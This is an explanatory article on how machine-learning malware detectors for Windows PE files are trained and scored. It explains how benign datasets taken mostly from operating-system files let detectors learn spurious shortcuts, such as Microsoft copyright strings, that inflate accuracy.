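# Unrepresentative benign files in malware-detection datasets and the risk of missed malware

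## How a malware detector is trained and scored

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom or giving a stranger control of a computer. An antivirus product has to pick it out from the far larger number of harmless programs on the same machine. For a long time, such products relied mainly on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. Signatures are little help with files that no analyst has seen, and there are many such files. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were found on only one machine.

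Machine learning is meant to close that gap. Engineers collect one set of malicious files and one set of benign files ("goodware" in some papers), and an algorithm learns which properties separate the two. The finished detector can then classify files that were in neither set, but its results depend on what the sets contained. According to Raff and Nicholas, most studies fill the benign set with operating-system files, the programs and libraries that come with a fresh installation of Windows. People also use a great deal of other software. It is hard to assess whether this mismatch only causes false alarms or also lets malware through without first knowing how a detector classifies a file and how researchers count its mistakes.

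### From a Windows program to a list of numbers

Windows stores programs and libraries in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with a short DOS-era header, followed by headers with the information Windows needs to load the program, such as the processor type, the size of the code and the address where execution starts. A table of sections comes next, followed by the sections themselves. Microsoft describes a section as "a chunk of code or data that logically belongs together". Compiled code is usually in a section named .text, initial data in .data, and icons and menus in a section for resources. Windows will load a file whatever its sections are called, but some names give useful hints. For example, UPX, a common packer (a tool that compresses a program and unpacks it again at run time), leaves behind sections named UPX0 and UPX1.

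A file's import table and strings also matter for detection. Most programs use functions from Windows libraries to open files or connect to a server, and the import table lists the functions that Windows should link when it loads the program. The list is only a hint of the program's behaviour because, as *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024) notes, a file can import a function that its code never calls. Strings are runs of readable text in the file, such as error messages, web addresses and file paths.

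A static detector works from this material without running the program. Its learning algorithm usually needs the same number of inputs for every file, so developers must choose how to convert files of different sizes into lists of fixed length. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presents the best-known method, with published features for 1.1 million PE files in eight groups: general information, headers, imports, exports, sections, a count of each byte value, a histogram of how random the bytes look in different parts of the file, and statistics on strings. One sample record describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions, no digital signature, a .text section of 3,584 bytes, and 170 strings averaging about eight characters.

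Function names must be converted to numbers before they can go into the list, and Anderson and Roth use feature hashing to do this. They reserve 1,024 positions for imported functions, and a fixed formula assigns each pair of library and function, such as kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA, to one of them. The imported functions therefore always yield 1,024 numbers, however many there are. Different names sometimes land in the same position, which loses a little information. All feature groups together came to 2,351 numbers per file in the original release and 2,381 in version 2, which *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) still uses as the common format for six datasets. The current version 3, from *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), has 2,568. The additions include details of the digital signature and 88 features for errors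 and warnings that occur when software tries to parse the file.

A detector can instead take a file's raw bytes as input. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that does this with inputs of around two million bytes. MalConv replaces each byte value with a short list of numbers that it learns during training, because using the value itself (0 to 255) would imply that byte 65 is closer in meaning to 66 than to 200, which is false for program code. It then passes 128 filters over the file in steps of 500 bytes and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file it occurs. This suits PE files, whose contents can be in almost any order. More recent designs replace the filters with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) compared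 one such design, MalwareFormer, with older networks on the first 50,000 bytes of each file.

Hand-designed features remain useful despite the arrival of raw-byte networks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested 30 detectors on identical data. Deep networks rivalled the feature-based models on accuracy, but most were slower, less resistant to manipulated files or worse on files from later years.

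Behavioural detection, which many papers call dynamic analysis, runs the file in an isolated system called a sandbox. The sandbox records which functions the program calls, which files and settings it changes and which servers it contacts. Running the file can expose actions that packing hides from a static detector, but it takes much more computing time, and some malware checks for a sandbox and changes its behaviour there.

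### Training, score and threshold

Each file used in training needs a label, malicious or benign. Datasets this large can't be labelled by hand, because an expert can spend ten hours on a single malicious file. Researchers mostly rely on VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through about 70 antivirus products. Anderson and Roth labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. They acknowledge that this makes the dataset relatively "easy", because it excludes the doubtful files in between. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties to one another flagged it. They labelled a file benign only if no product flagged it at least 30 days after it first appeared, which gives the antivirus companies time to update their products.

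The standard model on EMBER features is a set of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a file's numerical features (is the file larger than 200,000 bytes? is there anything in position 212 of the imports?), and each path ends in a small positive or negative number to add to the file's total. The algorithm builds the trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees and 600,000 labelled files. A last step converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps any question that helps separate the two labels in the training files, whether or not the question has anything to do with harm. The same is true of the patterns a neural network learns, since its training adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the scores fit the labels.

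Developers choose a threshold, and the detector labels every file that scores at or above it as malware. A lower threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.871, the EMBER baseline caught about 93% of the malware and raised a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of the benign test files. When Anderson and Roth allowed false alarms on 1% of benign files, it caught just over 98% of the malware.

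Any file therefore ends up as one of four outcomes. These are the counts that Eljamal and Hendawi report for MalwareFormer on 30,233 test files:

| | Called malware | Called benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 16,966 (caught) | 245 (missed) | 17,211 |
| Benign files | 253 (false alarms) | 12,769 (passed) | 13,022 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that the detector calls malware: 253 / 13,022 = 1.94%.
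- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of malware that it calls benign: 245 / 17,211 = 1.42%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), also "detection rate" or "recall", is the share of malware that it catches: 16,966 / 17,211 = 98.58%, or one minus the FNR.
- Accuracy is the share of all files that it gets right: 29,735 / 30,233 = 98.35%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign files passed: (98.58% + 98.06%) / 2 = 98.32%.

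Plain accuracy depends on the proportion of malicious files in the test set, and balanced accuracy corrects for this. A detector that labeled every file as malware would reach 57% accuracy on this test set, because 57% of the files are malicious. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

All of these figures hold for one threshold. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is a fair measure of ranking, but most of the area lies at false-positive rates too high for practical use. In tests by Eljamal and Hendawi, an older network, AvastNet, had a slightly higher AUC than MalwareFormer (99.68% against 99.61%) but produced more false positives and missed more malware at the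 threshold used. Many papers therefore report the TPR at a fixed FPR. At 1% FPR, the EMBER2024 baseline detects 94.48% of malicious files. That is below the figure for the 2018 data, but the new collection includes Android, Linux and PDF files and uses different labelling rules, so the difference doesn't show whether detectors have got worse.

### Why high accuracy says little about daily use

Accuracy can hide a high rate of false alarms because it combines them with missed malware in one figure. Eljamal and Hendawi looked separately at the 5,011 test files whose opening bytes were most random, typically because of compression or encryption. Accuracy on these files was 99.06%, higher than on the whole test set, but the FPR was 14.24%, meaning that roughly one in seven benign files was flagged as malware. These false alarms barely lowered accuracy because nearly all the files were malware;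 the published rates imply that only about 300 were benign.

The mix of files causes a larger problem once the detector is in use. Test sets often hold about as much malware as benign software. Joyce and colleagues, for example, drew equal numbers of both for each week. But almost every file on an endpoint, a computer in ordinary use, is harmless.

Suppose a detector scans 100,000 benign files and 10 malicious ones on an organisation's endpoints each day. At an FPR of 1%, it raises 1,000 false alarms. If it performs as the EMBER baseline did at that setting, it also catches 9.8 of the 10 malicious files on average, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. At an FPR of 0.1% and a detection rate of 93%, it raises 100 false alarms and 9.3 real ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on these files, compared with 99.0% for the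 detector that raises 1,000 false alarms.

Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the effect makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists the fallacy among ten common pitfalls, and 77% of the researchers surveyed for the paper agreed that it occurs frequently in security papers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats the list as current advice.

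Raff and Nicholas found that developers who take false alarms seriously usually aim for an FPR between 0.1% and 1%. Commercial products seem to do far better. Raff and Nicholas mention a test with fewer than 20 false alarms on more than a million files, a rate below 0.002%. That rate would mean at most two false alarms a day in the example above. But the exact make-up of the test set is not public, and the same detector at the same threshold can have a quite different FPR on other benign files.

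### What a random split leaves hidden

The simplest way to get a test set is to shuffle one collection of files, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised its training files, but it does not reveal a fault in the collection itself.

The benign files in a collection might all come from one version of a linker, the tool that assembles a finished program, while the malware comes from many. The linker version is one of the EMBER features, so training will readily produce the rule "this version means benign". The rule works on the training files and equally well on the test files, because a random split puts the same pattern in both. Gathering more files in the same way would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the error on such files more precise. The error that matters is the error on deployed benign files,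 the ones the detector has to judge in use.

Splitting by date is stricter. In both EMBER and EMBER2024, the test files appeared later than the training files, so the test measures how well a detector trained on older files handles newer ones. But a bias in how files are collected will affect both sets if it persists from month to month. Raff and colleagues therefore tested MalConv on two sets, one from the antivirus company that had supplied the training files and one from other sources. They gave more weight to the second result because files from a single supplier may share a bias.

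Distribution shift is a difference between the files a detector was trained or tested on and those it encounters later. Machine learning can be expected to work well on new files only if they are statistically similar to the old ones, and this similarity fades as compilers and libraries change and malware authors rewrite their code to avoid detection. Raff and Nicholas describe a 2015 experiment that divided files at 31 July 2014 by the compilation date in their headers; the detection rate at 0.1% FPR fell from 95.2% to 67.7%. Malware authors can forge that date, so the split was not perfectly clean. Shift can also be present from the first day of use, if the collection never resembled the files on real endpoints.

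A spurious feature is a property that separates the classes in one dataset because of how the files were collected rather than what they do. The linker version in the imagined collection is an example. Arp and colleagues describe a system for detecting network attacks whose training data contains many attacks from a single region. The system may learn to recognise a range of internet addresses rather than attacks. They add that a correlation that is spurious for one purpose can be a valid signal for another, so developers must first decide what the detector should recognise. When the test files come from the same collection, a spurious feature only improves the results. After a distribution shift, the detector can classify a benign program from a different linker as malware, and a malicious program from the familiar linker as benign.

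## Where the benign files come from

Researchers choose operating-system files as benign samples because other benign software is hard to collect, while millions of malware samples are available. Few choose them because they think these files are typical of what people run.

### Why benign software is harder to get than malware

Volunteers upload malware to public collections, and researchers catch more of it with honeypots, computers deliberately left open to infection. VirusShare, the largest public collection known to Joyce and colleagues, offered 41.7 million files in 2025, none of them benign. Benign programs don't spread by themselves, so honeypots don't catch them. For *RS-Del* (2023), a study of detectors that withstand edits to a file, the researchers could download an older dataset's malware from VirusShare, but they found no similar repository for its benign files and had to build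 their own.

Copyright explains much of the gap. Anderson and Roth list it among the main obstacles to a public dataset. They add that VirusTotal sells access to both malicious and benign files but forbids subscribers to share them. The large datasets therefore include the malicious files but not the benign ones. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, released 9.9 million malicious files, with two header fields changed so that Windows will not run them, but released only features extracted from the benign ones. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, in *BODMAS*, also published the malware and withheld the benign programs.

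EMBER and EMBER2024 contain features and hashes of benign and malicious files, not the files themselves. VirusTotal subscribers can use the hashes, which are digital fingerprints, to look up the originals, though more of the benign files are unavailable. Ponte and colleagues retrieved all but 8 of EMBER's 400,000 labelled malicious files, but could not get 50,006 of the 400,000 benign ones, or one in eight. The published features are enough to train decision trees. Researchers who use MalConv or a sandbox need the files themselves and must find benign ones elsewhere.

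Installers also make benign programs harder to collect and analyse. A program from a website usually arrives inside an installer, so a static detector reads mainly the installer's own code and a block of compressed data. In a sandbox, somebody has to click through the installation. *Behavioural Reports of Multi-Stage Malware* (2023) describes downloading applications by hand as tedious, and says that each one then had to be installed beforehand or its installer analysed in its place. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) left installers out of its malware sets because its sandbox could not operate the dialogs.

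Researchers also have to establish that a file is harmless. No quick test can prove that a program has no malicious routines, although finding one is enough to prove it malicious.

### The operating-system recipe

A Windows installation avoids nearly all of these problems. Any researcher can set one up, its programs are already unpacked, and files from Microsoft need little checking. Researchers usually combine these files with a public malware collection.

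Taking benign files from the operating system is an old practice. According to Anderson and Roth, PE-Miner, an early detector that many later papers cite, was trained on 1,447 benign operating-system files and about 16,000 malicious files. The Adobe Malware Classifier used about 16,000 benign files, mostly from Windows, and 100,000 malicious ones.

In *Malware Detection using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Rathore, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) used 11,688 malicious files from the Malicia project, which had gathered them from web servers in 2012 and 2013, and 2,819 default files from several versions of Windows. To correct the imbalance, they generated artificial benign examples by interpolating between real ones, which added data points but no new software. Their best model reached an accuracy of 99.78%, but the data included no benign programs from outside Windows.

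The imbalance was larger in a later study, *On the Effectiveness of Binary Emulation in Malware Classification* (Vouvoutsis, Casino and Patsakis, 2022). Its dataset had 70,477 malicious files from the public repository MalwareBazaar and 1,059 benign files from a single Windows 10 installation, a ratio of 67 to 1. To collect the benign files, the researchers listed every file on the drive and removed libraries, drivers and .NET programs. A full listing would also include any applications on that machine, but the number on a single machine is limited.

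The benign files in Rullo's *Phantomware* (October 2026) are harder to classify. The paper tests a way to detect new malware families from a handful of samples. Its malware came from BODMAS, which has no raw benign files for MalConv to read, so Rullo took half of a public set of 86,812 legitimate files. The paper describes these as extracted from "instances of various versions of Windows 7 and above". An instance of Windows can have any amount of other software on it, so it is unclear whether the set includes installed applications. Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques*, describe the same set as coming primarily from Windows versions, especially Microsoft software, and mention a possible bias. The set may include some applications, but it looks like a larger version of the older collections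 taken from Windows itself.

Other studies have also used those files. *AI-based Malware and Ransomware Detection Models* (2022) used them alongside EMBER and BODMAS. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) combined them with 2,000 benign files from another public dataset and 5,000 from System32, the main Windows system folder. The stated aim was to increase diversity and reduce bias, but the System32 files are again operating-system files. Any gap in the original set carries over to each study that reuses it.

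No survey seems to have counted how many papers follow the recipe. Raff and Nicholas come closest in their 2020 survey, where they say the resulting bias occurs in "almost all cited papers", with the significant exception of papers from companies that have private data. They give no number, and the later examples show that the practice continues but not how common it is.

Counting datasets by source would also require a rule for those that combine several sources. *A Static Malware Detection System Using Data Mining Methods* (2013) took its 10,592 clean programs from Download.com, Windows system files and the researchers' own laboratory, and compared them with 236,756 malicious ones. Oliveira, in *Malware Analysis Datasets*, combined programs from portableapps.com with the contents of Windows 7 directories. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) has 1,212 benign files from four sources, including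 GitHub releases and the Windows programs on the analysis machine. The paper warns that differences in behaviour between the two classes may partly reflect where the files came from, since all of the malware came from MalwareBazaar.

### What ordinary computers contain

Symantec, the company behind Norton antivirus, collected data from customers who agreed to share it. Li, Roundy and colleagues used this data in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017) to study billions of program files on those customers' computers. They call a file a singleton if it appears on exactly one machine. In 2015, 89% of the files were singletons, up from 81% in 2012. Raff and Nicholas cite a figure of 94% from this study, which is the share at any given moment and includes files that turn up on other machines later.

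Benign singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, even though malware authors vary their files to avoid signatures.

The largest cause is .NET, Microsoft's framework for writing and running programs. Developers distribute .NET programs in an intermediate language, which the framework compiles on each computer into machine code suited to that computer's hardware. The resulting file usually exists nowhere else. Microsoft's web server software also generates at least one library for every page that refers to .NET code, sometimes thousands on one machine.

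Other singletons come from tools such as Themida and Armadillo, which rewrite a program to make it harder to copy or tamper with. Some vendors put a serial number or licence key into each customer's copy. Some software, such as the programs that run daily tests on a company's build machine, is rare because hardly anyone uses it.

More than 94% of the machines had fewer than 100 singletons, and most singletons came from a small number of computers, often ones with developer tools such as Visual Studio. A detector that handles singletons badly could therefore work well on most computers but raise many false alarms on a developer's machine.

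The 94% figure overstates the variety of software, though. Two files count as different if they differ by a single bit, and thousands of generated web libraries may be very similar, so a modest sample might represent them well. The data are also from 2012 to 2015 and cover only Norton users who volunteered. Even so, a fresh Windows installation represents this population poorly because it has no in-house programs, no third-party software with licence keys and no libraries from a company's web pages.

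Detection was not easy on files from real endpoints either. Li and colleagues had labels for 16 million benign and 200,000 malicious singletons. After they filtered out the obviously benign files, their classifier caught 92% of the remaining malicious singletons at a false positive rate of 1.4%, which is above the range developers usually aim for.

### Wider sources and their gaps

Download sites are the simplest way to add third-party software. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2018) took 1,000 benign files from the folders of installed applications, of the kind available on CNET's download site, which avoided the installer problem. *Goodware Dataset used in "Disarming Visualization-Based Approaches in Malware Detection Systems"* (2024) contains 2,000 files from five sites, including Softonic and FileHippo, and from fresh installations of Windows 8 and 10. Many of these files are probably installers,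 because the programs from the sites were downloaded directly. Such sites favour free software with a wide audience and will rarely have in-house programs or expensive business software.

Package managers can supply a wider range of programs. Chocolatey installs Windows programs by name from a catalogue that its community maintains and moderates. The *RS-Del* researchers installed more than 300 packages on a Windows 7 machine and assumed that every PE file on it was benign. Dambra and colleagues installed all the community packages on a clean Windows 10 machine and collected the executables from its disk, including those that belong to Windows. Their set has 16,611 files from more than 1,400 signers, ranging from small companies to Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

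This is a large improvement on Windows alone, but Dambra and colleagues kept only 32-bit programs. They also dropped any file that more than three VirusTotal products flagged, to exclude borderline cases such as hacking and scanning tools. Administrators have legitimate uses for such tools, and a detector is especially likely to mistake them for malware, so a test without them will tend to show too few false alarms.

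VirusTotal is a much larger source of benign files. EMBER's 400,000 labelled benign files date from 2017 or earlier, and their records give no product names. EMBER2024 collected files in the week they were first submitted, under fixed quotas. Each week it took 15,000 benign 32-bit programs, 5,000 64-bit programs and 2,500 .NET programs, for a total of 1.44 million benign Windows files over 64 weeks. The malware quotas were identical, so a detector cannot use "32-bit" as a sign of malware. EMBER2024 also excluded files over 100 MB and near-duplicates within each week. However, its mix of files reflects what was available on VirusTotal, not what is installed on endpoints.

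A file reaches VirusTotal only if someone submits it. Subscribers can download what others upload, so companies have good reason not to upload their in-house programs. Libraries that .NET compiles on a single machine are probably underrepresented there too.

Security vendors see files that nobody uploads to a public site. SOREL-20M's recommended splits cover January 2017 to April 2019 and contain about 9.5 million benign files, with labels drawn from several sources inside the industry. Harang and Rudd break down the malware by behaviour but don't do the same for the benign software. The benign share rises from 40% in the training period to 68% in the test period.

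BODMAS is much smaller, with 77,142 benign files, but Yang and colleagues specify that these should represent the benign programs in "real world traffic". Traffic would leave out files that a computer generates for itself. The benign files go back to 2007, while the malware starts in August 2019, so a file's age could become a spurious feature. However, at most 23% of the benign files are older than the malware, since the monthly counts place 59,577 of them in October 2019 or later.

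| Benign set | Source | Benign files | Period | Known or likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues | Several versions of Windows | 2,819 | Study from 2019 | Third-party and in-house software |
| Vouvoutsis and colleagues | One Windows 10 installation | 1,059 | Study from 2022 | Libraries, .NET programs, anything not on that machine |
| *Goodware Dataset* | Five download sites, Windows 8 and 10 | 2,000 | Published 2024 | In-house and expensive business software |
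| Dambra and colleagues | Chocolatey packages on Windows 10 | 16,611 | Study from 2023 | 64-bit programs, borderline tools, in-house software |
| EMBER | Files available on VirusTotal | 400,000 | 2017 and earlier | Files with any detection, files nobody submitted |
| EMBER2024 (Windows part) | New submissions to VirusTotal | 1.44 million | September 2023 to December 2024 | As for EMBER, and files over 100 MB |
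| SOREL-20M | Security vendors | 9.5 million | January 2017 to April 2019 | Mix of software unknown |
| BODMAS | One security company | 77,142 | 2007 to September 2020 | Files generated on the endpoint |

### How VirusTotal labels shape the benign set

Most of these sets rely on VirusTotal for at least part of their labelling, but they differ in how many detections they require to call a file malicious. Suppose that ten unrelated antivirus products flag a network scanning tool. EMBER2024 would label the tool malicious, because its threshold is five detections. EMBER would leave it out, because it excludes files with between 1 and 40 detections. Raff and Nicholas cite a comparison of labelling rules that found a cut-off of 15 to be a reasonable compromise, and that rule would label the tool benign.

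Even the strictest rule, which requires no detections at all, can let malware into the benign set. EMBER2024 has a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 files that no antivirus product flagged at first but that enough products flagged at least 30 days later for the files to be labeled malicious. Such cases are rare, but because of this risk Dambra and colleagues relied on Chocolatey's moderators rather than on detection counts alone. Waiting longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because antivirus products sometimes stop detecting old malware. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan their tests around EMBER2024 and BODMAS and state that the labels in these datasets are not ground truth.

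The strict rule also removes benign files that antivirus products flag by mistake, and it removes some kinds more often than others. Raff and Nicholas report that false alarms are fairly common on new files and can be significantly more common on packed benign files. The rescans for EMBER2024 help with new releases, but not with a packed or copy-protected program that one product keeps flagging. Such a program never enters the benign set, although customers may run it every day. The detector is then trained without benign examples of that kind, and the test set has none that could reveal the detector's false alarms on them.

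## What a detector learns from Windows files

A detector can separate Windows files from malware almost perfectly while learning very little about malware. Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, found this while trying to explain why a method that only checks whether a file contains certain short runs of bytes had reached accuracies of 95% or more in earlier studies. Their own first models also did well in cross-validation, where each part of the training data is used in turn as the test set, but did badly on files from other sources. They then obtained a second collection from an antivirus company and compared it with the first.

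### Two collections of files

Group A was collected in the usual way. Its training set combined 175,875 malicious files from VirusShare with 269,431 benign ones, nearly all from versions of Windows such as XP, 7 and 10. The other 1,195 benign files came from portablefreeware.com, a site for programs that run without installation, and from Cygwin and MinGW, two packages of Unix-style tools for Windows. The test set had 43,967 more files from VirusShare and 21,854 benign files from Windows 8. The team kept Windows 8 out of the training set so that no version of Windows would appear in both sets.

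The antivirus company supplied Group B from a larger collection meant to represent the non-Microsoft programs on desktop computers. Group B had 200,000 malicious and 200,000 benign files for training, and 40,000 malicious and 37,349 benign files for testing. Its training set was similar in size to Group A's. A further 81,733 malicious files from Open Malware, another public collection, were used only for testing.

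### How the models worked

A byte n-gram is a run of n consecutive bytes. A seven-byte file contains two 6-grams, bytes 1 to 6 and bytes 2 to 7, and a file of 100,000 bytes contains up to 99,995 different ones. The Group B training files had almost 36 billion distinct 6-grams, 88% of which occurred only once. Raff and colleagues kept the 200,000 that occurred in the most files. They represented each file as a list of 200,000 ones and zeros, with a one for each of these 6-grams that the file contained.

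Their main model was logistic regression, which gives each 6-gram a weight. To classify a file, the model adds up the weights of the 6-grams in it. A positive total s means malware and a negative total means benign. Models of this kind usually also have a constant term, which decides the verdict on a file with none of the chosen 6-grams. Training looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

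|w₁| + |w₂| + … + C × Σ log(1 + exp(−y × s))

Here y is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a benign one, and Σ adds up the errors over all training files. A malicious file with a total of 3 adds 0.05 to the errors, while one with a total of −3 adds 3.05. The terms before C are the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight. A weight stays above or below zero only if it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero, which removes their 6-grams from the model.

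C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on the model's weights. When C is very small, the model uses only the few most useful 6-grams. The team raised C in 300 steps, which showed the order in which 6-grams entered the model and how many it needed for a given accuracy. They repeated the work with Elastic-Net, a variant with a second penalty that makes it easier to keep several overlapping 6-grams.

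### The results

The L1 model trained on Group A reached a balanced accuracy of 99.7% on the Group A test set and 68.1% on Group B. Random guessing would score 50%. The model trained on Group B reached 94.5% on its own test set and 87.3% on Group A.

Keeping Windows 8 for the test set did not expose the problem, since all versions of Windows come from the same company. The model had learned a rule that held for Windows files it had never seen but failed for most other software. The papers on this experiment call this overfitting, though the word usually means memorising the training files, which this model had not done.

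The small number of 6-grams the detector needed was an early warning. In cross-validation, an L1 model with ten 6-grams was 91% accurate on Group A, and one with four 6-grams was 71% accurate on Group B. Elastic-Net models with about 40 6-grams reached 94% on Group A and 72% on Group B. It would be strange if ten short runs of program code could separate hundreds of thousands of unrelated malicious and benign programs.

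### Fragments of a copyright notice

The chosen 6-grams explain the high scores. Windows programs can carry a block of version information with the product's name, its maker and a copyright notice. This text takes two bytes per character, so a 6-gram covers about three letters. The most restricted L1 model for Group A used sixteen 6-grams, and eight of them contain pieces of "Microsoft Corporation": " Mi", "Cor", "orp", "rpo" and "ora", some at two offsets. Two more include the © sign.

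Another of the 16, the bytes 4C 00 16 00 01 00, fits the way Windows stores version information, though Raff and colleagues don't interpret it. There it would mark the start of an entry 76 bytes long with a value of 22 characters. An entry for the company name "Microsoft Corporation" has exactly those lengths, counting the zero that ends the name. The remaining five fit VarFileInfo, a standard label that other companies' programs can also contain, so those programs could match some of the 16.

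The team also trained models on whole strings of at least four readable characters. With Group A, these models did as well as the 6-gram models on both test sets, so the 6-grams seem to have added nothing to a plain text search. With Group B, the text models did worse than the 6-gram models. The 6-gram method could evidently pick up more than text, but training on Group A did not require this.

Raff and colleagues concluded that the Group A model had learned to detect whether a file was a Windows executable. It labeled a file malware by default, and benign only if it found enough signs of Windows.

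They checked this on the 1,195 benign files that did not come from Windows. The model flagged 39% of the Cygwin and MinGW files and 43% of those from portablefreeware.com, although all of them were labeled benign in its training set. These files were only 0.44% of the 269,431 benign training files, so misclassifying about 40% of them produced about 480 errors, too few to noticeably lower overall accuracy or justify a more complicated rule. Including a few third-party programs in a benign set therefore may not remove the shortcut.

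The false-positive rate on Group B was probably even higher. The model's balanced accuracy there was 68.1%, so if it caught about 97% of the malware, as it did in Open Malware, it must have flagged about 61% of the benign files.

### Why the biased model caught more of Open Malware

The biased L1 model, trained on Group A, looks better on Open Malware. It caught 96.9% of these files, while the L1 model trained on Group B caught 81.1%.

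Open Malware contains no benign files, however, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. A program that labelled every file as malware would catch 100% of it. The Group A model labelled nearly all software from outside Windows as malware, and none of Open Malware came from Windows. The model also had an advantage because volunteers supply both Open Malware and VirusShare, and Raff and colleagues expected the two collections to be similar. The published figures don't allow a fair comparison, which would set both models to the same false-positive rate on the same third-party software and then count the malware each caught.

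The Group B model still missed almost one in five files in a public malware collection. The team saw this as a sign that byte n-grams carry over poorly to new sources, even with better training data.

### Other explanations for the drop

The malware in the two groups also came from different sources. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, classed 77,613 of Group B's 200,000 malicious training files as adware, which displays unwanted advertising. In Group A, it found only 1,924 such files among 175,875. ClamAV's categories are rough, and it failed to recognise many files in both groups, but this gap is too large to ignore. A model trained on Group A may have missed some of the adware, which would also lower its accuracy on Group B. Raff and colleagues could have separated the two causes by training a model on VirusShare malware and the company's benign files, but they did not. The fall from 99.7%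 to 68.1% therefore does not measure the effect of the benign files alone.

A change of malware cannot explain the false alarms on Cygwin, MinGW and portable freeware, since those files are benign and were in the training set. It also cannot explain why pieces of Microsoft's name were among the first features the model selected. Malware alone is also a poor explanation for why the model trained on Windows files lost 32 points on the other group's test while the one trained on varied software lost 7, since both tests contained malware unfamiliar to the model.

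Group B was meant to exclude Microsoft files, but ordinary computers hold many of them, and the Group A model would label nearly all of them benign. Its accuracy across all the files on such a computer would therefore be higher than its 68.1% on Group B. Group B is still a fair test for other software, which is where the Group A model fails. The exclusion also makes the Group B model's 87.3% on the Group A test more impressive, because all the benign files in that test came from Windows 8.

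Wrong labels can have only a small effect on the accuracy. ClamAV flagged 1.4% of the benign test files in Group B, and about two thirds of the 50 flagged files sent to VirusTotal had six or more detections. Even if all flagged files with that many detections were malware, they would make up only 0.9% of the benign test set and change the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The 2016 study also tested an older method, boosted decision trees on a small selection of n-grams. Logistic regression can only add up weights, but boosted trees can learn rules that depend on combinations of features. Trained on Group A, they did even worse on Group B, at 62.0%, so the simplicity of logistic regression doesn't seem to explain its poor result.

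In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017) then changed the features too, using 115 values from the first three headers of each file, such as table sizes and the intended processor, and leaving out the import table. They trained two kinds of decision-tree model, Random Forest and Extra Trees, on the same two groups. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first two test sets and the share of files detected for Open Malware.

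| Model and features | Trained on | Group A test | Group B test | Open Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 logistic regression, 6-grams | A | 99.7% | 68.1% | 96.9% |
| L1 logistic regression, 6-grams | B | 87.3% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| Boosted trees, 6-grams | A | 99.1% | 62.0% | 96.2% |
| Boosted trees, 6-grams | B | 72.8% | 85.5% | 49.5% |
| Extra Trees, header values | A | 99.1% | 69.9% | 99.9% |
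| Extra Trees, header values | B | 86.4% | 80.7% | 85.5% |
| Random Forest, header values | A | 99.5% | 71.5% | 95.5% |
| Random Forest, header values | B | 78.9% | 82.3% | 64.4% |

All four models trained on Group A scored at least 99% on their own test set and 72% or less on Group B. They also caught more of Open Malware than their counterparts trained on Group B, so a developer who compared only detection rates on a malware-only collection would pick the biased Group A version of each model.

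Deleting the words "Microsoft Corporation" from the training files would not remove the shortcut. The header values contain no version text, but Microsoft's build tools and settings can still leave a recognisable pattern in them.

A badly chosen threshold can't be the whole explanation either, because the AUC, which covers all thresholds, was 0.999 on Group A but only about 0.72 on Group B. In more than a quarter of random pairs of one benign and one malicious file from Group B, the benign file scored higher. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the detector would have missed more malware.

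### What this means for earlier results

Several well-known results may rest on the same shortcut, including those of PE-Miner, the early detector trained on operating-system files. Anderson and Roth cite a suggestion that its model mainly separates Windows files from all others. Raff and colleagues had a similar suspicion. PE-Miner's AUC was 0.991, higher than they could reach with Group B and close to the 0.999 they got with Group A. Outsiders can't check this because PE-Miner's benign files were never published. The header models trained on Group B still worked fairly well, so the general approach may be sound even if the published accuracy is too high.

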